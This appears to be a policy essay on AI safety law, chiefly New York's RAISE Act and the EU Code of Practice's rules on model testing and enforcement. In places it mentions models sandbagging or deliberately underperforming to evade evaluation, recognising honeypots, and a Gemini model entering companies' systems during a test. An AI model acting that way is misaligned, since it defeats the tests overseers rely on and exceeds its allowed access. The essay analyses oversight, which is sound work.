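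Masley (2026), in *AI safety “isn’t scientific” but that doesn’t matter much*, accepts that the central predictions about existential risk from AI can't now be tested in the way that physics can. He observes that the same is true of forecasts of war and theories of nuclear deterrence, which governments can hardly ignore. This is a good reply to anyone who would dismiss the risk as unscientific, but it doesn't support any particular test or threshold, and the argument about premature rules is mostly about tests and thresholds.

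The case for early disclosure duties therefore seems stronger than the case for early pass marks. A useless disclosure duty mainly creates paperwork, and the state can repeal it, whereas a wrong pass mark can block safe models or give dangerous ones official approval. But disclosure alone doesn't stop a dangerous release, so a legislature that takes severe harms seriously would also need some power to intervene when the evidence is alarming but incomplete.

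### Whether flexible duties are too vague to enforce

Carey argues that the AI Act builds uncertainty into the law instead of resolving it. The Act makes systemic risk an open-ended category and leaves key decisions about what it covers to the companies it regulates. He adds that compliance may make a model look safe when nobody has settled whether it is. Carey still wants general-purpose AI to be regulated, but he criticizes the concept of systemic risk.

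The criticism is strongest for questions of degree, such as whether a provider has reduced a risk enough. Two competent experts could disagree about that, and a court would struggle to choose between them. But a flexible law also contains many duties that a regulator can check as either met or not met, such as publishing a framework, running a promised test or reporting an incident within 72 hours.

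New York also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. Suppose a model fails in 20 independent attempts at an attack, and its developer announces that the tests show it "cannot" carry out the attack. Those results are compatible with a success rate of almost 14%. A regulator could show that the announcement went beyond the evidence without having a validated measure of danger.

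Duties that bind a company to its own framework reward vague promises. A developer that commits to 300 trials breaks the law if it runs 200, while one that commits to "appropriate testing" can probably run 20 without penalty. Many frameworks were already vague, and the threat of a fine gives company lawyers another reason to keep them that way. New York's requirement to describe matters "in detail" should help somewhat, depending on how strictly the state interprets it.

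The fines are small relative to revenue. ZwillGen (2025) gives California's maximum as $1 million per violation, and New York's will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, a maximum first fine in New York would be 0.2% of annual revenue. If that company had promised a laboratory trial as expensive as Active Site's, it would save about $900,000 by skipping the trial and paying the fine. Damage to its reputation might deter it more than the fine would.

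States are nevertheless preparing to enforce these laws. New York announced a dedicated team on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). California had sued OpenAI two days earlier. The California Attorney General's Office alleges in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. A court can decide whether OpenAI misled people by comparing the company's statements with what it knew. Deciding whether its safeguards were adequate requires the kind of open judgement that worries critics of flexible duties, though courts make similar judgements about reasonable care in negligence cases.

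A New York bill would make the duties more specific over time. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in May, would require the state office to set minimum standards for safety frameworks by July 2028. The standards would have to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk", and the office would review them every year in light of new science, technical advances and incidents. Officials could then replace an outdated requirement without returning to the legislature, and a company could no longer comply by promising very little. The office would still have to decide what level of risk is unreasonable, and it would need enough technical staff to avoid copying current industry practice.

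## Voluntary codes of practice and the quality of the evidence

New York's bill would let officials specify the details of a flexible duty after the legislature has passed it. The EU already does something similar through a code of practice, which explains how companies can meet a general legal duty. Independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and companies choose whether to sign it. Its Safety and Security chapter covers the duties in Article 55 of the AI Act and describes in some detail what makes a test trustworthy.

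### Why the EU chose a code

The European Commission's original 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them in a hurry after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. A year later, the governments of France, Germany and Italy objected to "un-tested norms" for these models and suggested "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The final Act adopted part of that idea. Its duties are binding, but a code can spell them out until a harmonised standard exists. The Commission had not requested such a standard when the Code appeared.

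The AI Office appointed 13 unpaid experts to lead the drafting, most of them specialists in computer science or AI governance. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting in September 2024. The experts published three drafts and finished on 10 July 2025, two months after the legal deadline. Unlike European standards bodies, which work by consensus, the experts could adopt rules that most participants opposed, and sometimes did.

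AI developers had their own workshops with the experts, while other participants relied mainly on written comments and four plenary meetings. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible, called the Code "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. Developers know their technology best, but the Code is meant to improve the tests these same companies run. Until July 2030, the experts need the AI Office's permission to disclose details of the drafting, so outsiders will struggle to find out which clauses the companies influenced.

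### What a signature means in law

Twenty-six companies signed the code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

Under Article 56 of the Act, the AI Office and a board of member states assess whether a code adequately covers the legal duties. They published a favourable assessment on 1 August 2025, and signatories can now use their adherence to the Code to demonstrate compliance. But Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* quotes a passage of the Code stating that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The Commission could therefore decide that a company followed the Code and still broke the law.

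Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign still has to show that it meets the Act's duties. The Commission has warned that such companies may receive more requests for information. Signatories can expect more trust, and the Commission may reduce their fines if they kept their commitments.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. These commitments were not legally binding, so no regulator could penalise a company for breaking them. According to the think tank interface (2025), the Code translates the AI Act's broad requirements into specific technical measures.

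| | Seoul commitments | The Code | Harmonised standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | governments and companies | independent experts | European standards bodies |
| Legal duty behind it | none | AI Act, Article 55 | AI Act, Article 55 |
| Effect of following it | reputation only | helps demonstrate compliance | presumption of conformity |

The Code's weaker protection is an advantage while the methods are immature, because the Commission can reject a poor test without first withdrawing a standard.

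### What counts as a rigorous test

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires evaluations to have "high scientific and technical rigour", which Appendix 3.1 divides into internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

Internal validity means that results are as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting and free from methodological faults that could undermine them. Providers may show this with large enough samples, measures of statistical power, repeated runs under different conditions, close reading of transcripts, or steps to keep test questions out of training data. They may also hide information that could bias human graders, or report how often the graders agree. The developers of Intercode would probably have found the wrong filename if they had read transcripts closely, as this list suggests. The list doesn't include checking automated judges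 against people, although such judges now score many safety tests.

The definition of external validity sets a higher standard than the suggested ways of showing it. Results must be "suitably calibrated" to stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test, but a provider may show this by documenting the test environment, how it differs from the real world, and how varied it is. A provider could accurately record that its simulated office contains no real customers without knowing whether the model treats real customers differently. To calibrate the test, the provider would have to compare the results with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did.

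Reproducibility means getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, so that others can check or improve on them. Providers can demonstrate it by having their tests repeated independently or by giving the AI Office secure access to their code and data. Secure access would let the Office inspect a weapons-related test that the public can't see.

Construct validity isn't mentioned by name. A regulator could argue that a test of the wrong property has a flawed method, or that its results don't carry over to the real world. An explicit requirement would have been clearer, given how many benchmark designers offer no evidence of construct validity.

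### Elicitation, time and outside evaluators

Appendix 3.2 requires at least state-of-the-art elicitation. Testers must minimise the risk that they miss some of the model's ability and the risk that it deceives them, for instance by sandbagging. They must at least match the elicitation skills of the relevant attackers and the tools the model will have in ordinary use.

The provider decides who the relevant attackers are, because it writes the risk scenarios. For model theft, the Code describes one kind of attacker as about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. It has no similar description for people who misuse a model. A provider that assumes a lone amateur can therefore defend a lower minimum than one that assumes a funded team, though the general duty to use state-of-the-art techniques limits how low it can go.

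Under Appendix 3.4, evaluation teams must have adequate time, computing resources, staff and access, including access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most risks and methods. That is enough time for METR's usual measurement, but half the length of Active Site's laboratory trial. It is much longer than the few days some outside testers were getting in July 2026.

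Appendix 3.5 requires independent outside evaluators as well as internal ones, with two exceptions. The first covers models that count as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The second applies if a provider searches early for evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still fails to appoint anyone qualified. The provider must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

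This second exception keeps a shortage of qualified evaluators from blocking a release. But the provider also influences whether evaluators apply, and it may find no one if it announces the call during a busy month or offers poor terms. The Code lets the provider decide how much a missing outside test should count against the model.

The AI Office is developing a scoring system for evaluators' qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* summarises a July 2026 workshop where experts from 19 organisations discussed the proposal. The Code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider. A strict reading might exclude organisations that rely on developers for free use of their models. Excluding them would make the remaining evaluators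 more credible, but would leave fewer of them and make the second exception easier to use.

The Code also requires providers to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access after release. Providers may not retaliate against them for testing a model or publishing results if the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service. Normally a provider can delay publication for at most 30 business days. The Code gives much of the protection that Stanford HAI recommended for independent researchers, but only to evaluators the provider has selected under its published criteria.

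### From test results to a decision

Measure 3.3 requires providers to model each systemic risk with at least state-of-the-art methods, building on their scenarios. Measure 3.4 requires them to estimate the probability and severity of harm, either as a probability distribution or in a single word such as "moderate". One provider could publish a simulation with every input listed, while another could choose a word after an internal discussion, though it would still have to show that it had used a state-of-the-art method.

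Under Measure 4.1, providers then compare the risk with criteria they set themselves. For the main severe risks, they must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, and they may add propensities or risk estimates. Capability tiers are practical because capabilities are easier to measure than risk. Providers must also take their risk estimate into account and justify their tiers, so a capability score alone shouldn't determine the result.

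The decision must also include a safety margin. When setting it, providers must consider later improvements in the model, weak elicitation, safeguards that attackers may get around, and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". This last item comes closest to requiring predictive validity.

A provider could calculate such a margin for common faults. In Sheahan and Carroll's study, 95% of the predicted rates of bad behaviour were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. If a provider's forecasts were equally accurate and it wanted to keep a fault below 0.1% of replies, it could require a predicted rate below about 0.009%. It could safely reduce the margin as its forecasts improved.

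There is hardly any record to use for severe risks. The incidents of 2026 add a few entries, such as Anthropic's admission that its auditing gave no warning of misalignment as severe as Mythos 5's. This is a reason for a wider margin in later assessments, but it doesn't show how wide the margin should be. The clause would be more useful if providers had to record a numerical prediction with each assessment and compare it with the outcome a year later.

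### "Best practice" and "state of the art"

The Code's glossary defines best practice as the methods "accepted amongst providers" of the most advanced models as the best available. The drafters expected only about 5 to 15 companies to have these duties. If those companies all accept an automated grader whose grades nobody has compared with human grades, using it could count as best practice.

The definition matters less for model evaluations, elicitation and risk modelling, which must be at least state of the art, than for whatever the Code requires to be "appropriate". That includes the safety margin, the number and detail of the risk scenarios, the monitoring after release, and the safeguards. A provider can meet this requirement through best practice, the state of the art or something newer. Common practice isn't enough on its own, because an appropriate method must also be suitable for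 assessing or reducing the risk. But when the evidence about suitability is unclear, a provider can conveniently defend its method by pointing out that every competitor uses it.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues that the AI Office is enforcing rules whose terms providers partly define for themselves. Providers decide what "safe" means, which results are conclusive and when to stop testing, and she argues that they don't have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public classification that would make the choices visible without dictating them. Signatories do have to record key decisions and their reasons for choosing a particular method, but they give this record to the AI Office only on request.

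The state of the art is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology", which goes beyond best practice. This forefront is easy to recognise for some tasks. For example, an evaluator who tries a single prompt, without giving the model tools or further training, is plainly behind it. It is much harder to recognise in risk modelling, because neither scenario-based estimates nor Bayesian networks have a record of successful predictions. An official who had to decide which was at the forefront would be judging how sophisticated the methods look.

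A provider may also depart from the usual methods if it can demonstrate equal or better safety by more efficient means. This rewards useful inventions, but demonstrating that requires a trustworthy way to measure safety, which the field lacks.

### The exemption for similar models

The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models saves providers from repeating work on models that add no risk. Providers that use it do not need outside evaluation of the risk concerned and do not have to give outsiders access after release. If the exemption applies to every risk, the provider may also skip the six-monthly updates to its report.

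To qualify, the new model must not raise any risk scenario that differs materially from those of a "safe reference model". It must score no higher than the reference model on lightweight benchmarks of general and risk-related capabilities, within a negligible margin of error. The provider must also know of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could materially raise the risk. A model released before the Code was published can serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's full assessment, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

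Chance errors on the benchmarks are a smaller problem than they might seem. Suppose the reference model's true success rate is 30% and the new model's is 40%. On a benchmark of 50 tasks with independent results, the new model would score no higher than the reference model about 17% of the time. With six such benchmarks and independent errors, it would almost never do so on all six. But a model identical to the reference model would usually fail too, since it would have only about a 3% chance of scoring no higher on all six. Providers will therefore want a generous reading of "negligible", and much depends on how the AI Office interprets it.

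Small increases could also add up. The Code lets providers disregard a minor rise in capability that doesn't materially increase the risk, and it doesn't clearly prevent a model accepted on that basis from becoming the reference for the next one. If each of ten successive models scored two points higher than the one before, the last would score 20 points above the original reference model.

Capability benchmarks also miss differences in propensity. A condition about "known differences" does little to catch a difference that the provider has seen and dismissed, as Anthropic did with the two versions of Mythos 5. A model that deliberately underperformed on the light benchmarks could also escape the outside evaluation most likely to expose it.

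### The drafters' safeguards

The drafters anticipated some of these problems. Signatories accept that every measure should serve the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk, an approach lawyers call purposive interpretation, so a provider can't defend a useless test merely because it fits the wording. If a company documents that its test is nothing like real use and then relies on the score anyway, the AI Office could argue that it has defeated the purpose of the external validity requirement. However, providers can't always tell in advance what the Office will accept.

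The Code also invokes the precautionary principle where scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment. However, it uses the principle only to say that providers should consider current trends in adoption and research when they identify risks. Most of the precaution in a release decision has to come from the safety margin.

In a statement published with the chapter, its lead authors recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases and continuous guidance from the AI Office. The guidance matters more than the reviews because the state of the art changes quickly. Providers also have to update their reports if new findings materially undermine the external validity of their tests or materially improve the available methods. For instance, a published study showing that models recognise a common honeypot could oblige every signatory that relied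 on that honeypot to revisit its conclusions.

### Better evidence or borrowed authority

The Code could improve the evidence most directly through disclosure. Before releasing a model, a provider must give the AI Office a report containing all relevant test results, the scoring and elicitation methods, and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection stops the provider from showing only its best transcripts. Five samples have a 92% chance of including a technical fault that affects 40% of runs, but only a 5% chance of including misbehaviour that occurs in 1% of runs. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but would need about 300 for a 95% chance of seeing that misbehaviour.

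Signatories must also report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, even if no one was injured. New York's definition of a critical incident would exclude many such cases. The Code also encourages companies to share test methods, which would make their results easier to compare.

Most of this information goes only to the AI Office. Companies publish summaries where these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove commercially sensitive details. The regulator may therefore learn far more than independent scientists, which makes the quality of its staff crucial. The lead authors had urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began.

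The Code could make weak evidence look official. A company can truthfully announce that it follows an EU code requiring scientific rigour, and a customer may take this as proof that its tests are valid. The Commission has said its enforcement will focus on whether signatories keep their commitments. If officials mainly check that each section of a report exists, a provider could satisfy them with a well-documented test that has no predictive value.

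Researchers could find out which effect is stronger by comparing reports from before and after the Code. They could count the reports that include error bars, the reports that check automated graders against people, and the reports that show outside testers had at least 20 business days. If these counts rose among signatories but not among other developers, that would suggest the Code had improved testing practice, although companies that sign may have been more careful to begin with. To learn whether the evidence itself had improved, researchers would also have to check whether the newer assessments made better predictions.

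### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself and require corrective measures. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million. For a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion, 3% would be €300 million, far more than the $1 million New York can impose for a first violation.

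The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser on testing and opened a channel for whistleblowers, which the Code's drafters had recommended. According to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Virkkunen said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

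Access has been slow even for the EU. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports a delay of about three months.

After the testing incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The AI Office considered them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. Stanciuc (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission is now preparing formal investigations of both companies. These could open in December 2026 or slip to January. Officially, the Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

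The main legal dispute is whether the Act covers the two incidents, which both took place during tests. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that this puts testing beyond the Commission's reach. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. More companies now have an interest in the answer, since Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a security test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes that case.

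The Code partly supports the Commission's position, because signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. But its commitments apply only to general-purpose models with systemic risk as the Act defines them. If a research model that a company never intends to release falls outside that definition, the Code doesn't cover it, even if the company has signed. The Commission's position is easier to defend for a model being prepared for the market, since the provider will have duties for it on release and much of the evidence comes from tests done beforehand.

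A broad exemption would leave the most dangerous tests, including those with safeguards removed, to the companies' own judgement. However, fining companies over incidents they disclosed could discourage others from searching their records. Under the Code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission could preserve that principle by penalising poor containment or late reporting, and treating a prompt search and full disclosure as reasons for a lower fine.

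Official guidance on the Code's vaguer terms has begun to appear. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2026) interprets the commitment on who manages risk inside a company. It analyses the commitment's wording and purpose, compares practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with a checklist. A similar study of Appendix 3 could settle how many tasks make a large enough sample, or what evidence shows that a test result holds in real use. For now, the AI Office's workshop on outside evaluators addresses only some of these questions. The Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's scientific service, has published a collection of outside studies on evaluating general-purpose models under the Act, but the collection doesn't interpret the Code. The AI Office has also asked experts for advice on evaluators who work inside companies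 (European Commission, *Call for participants*).
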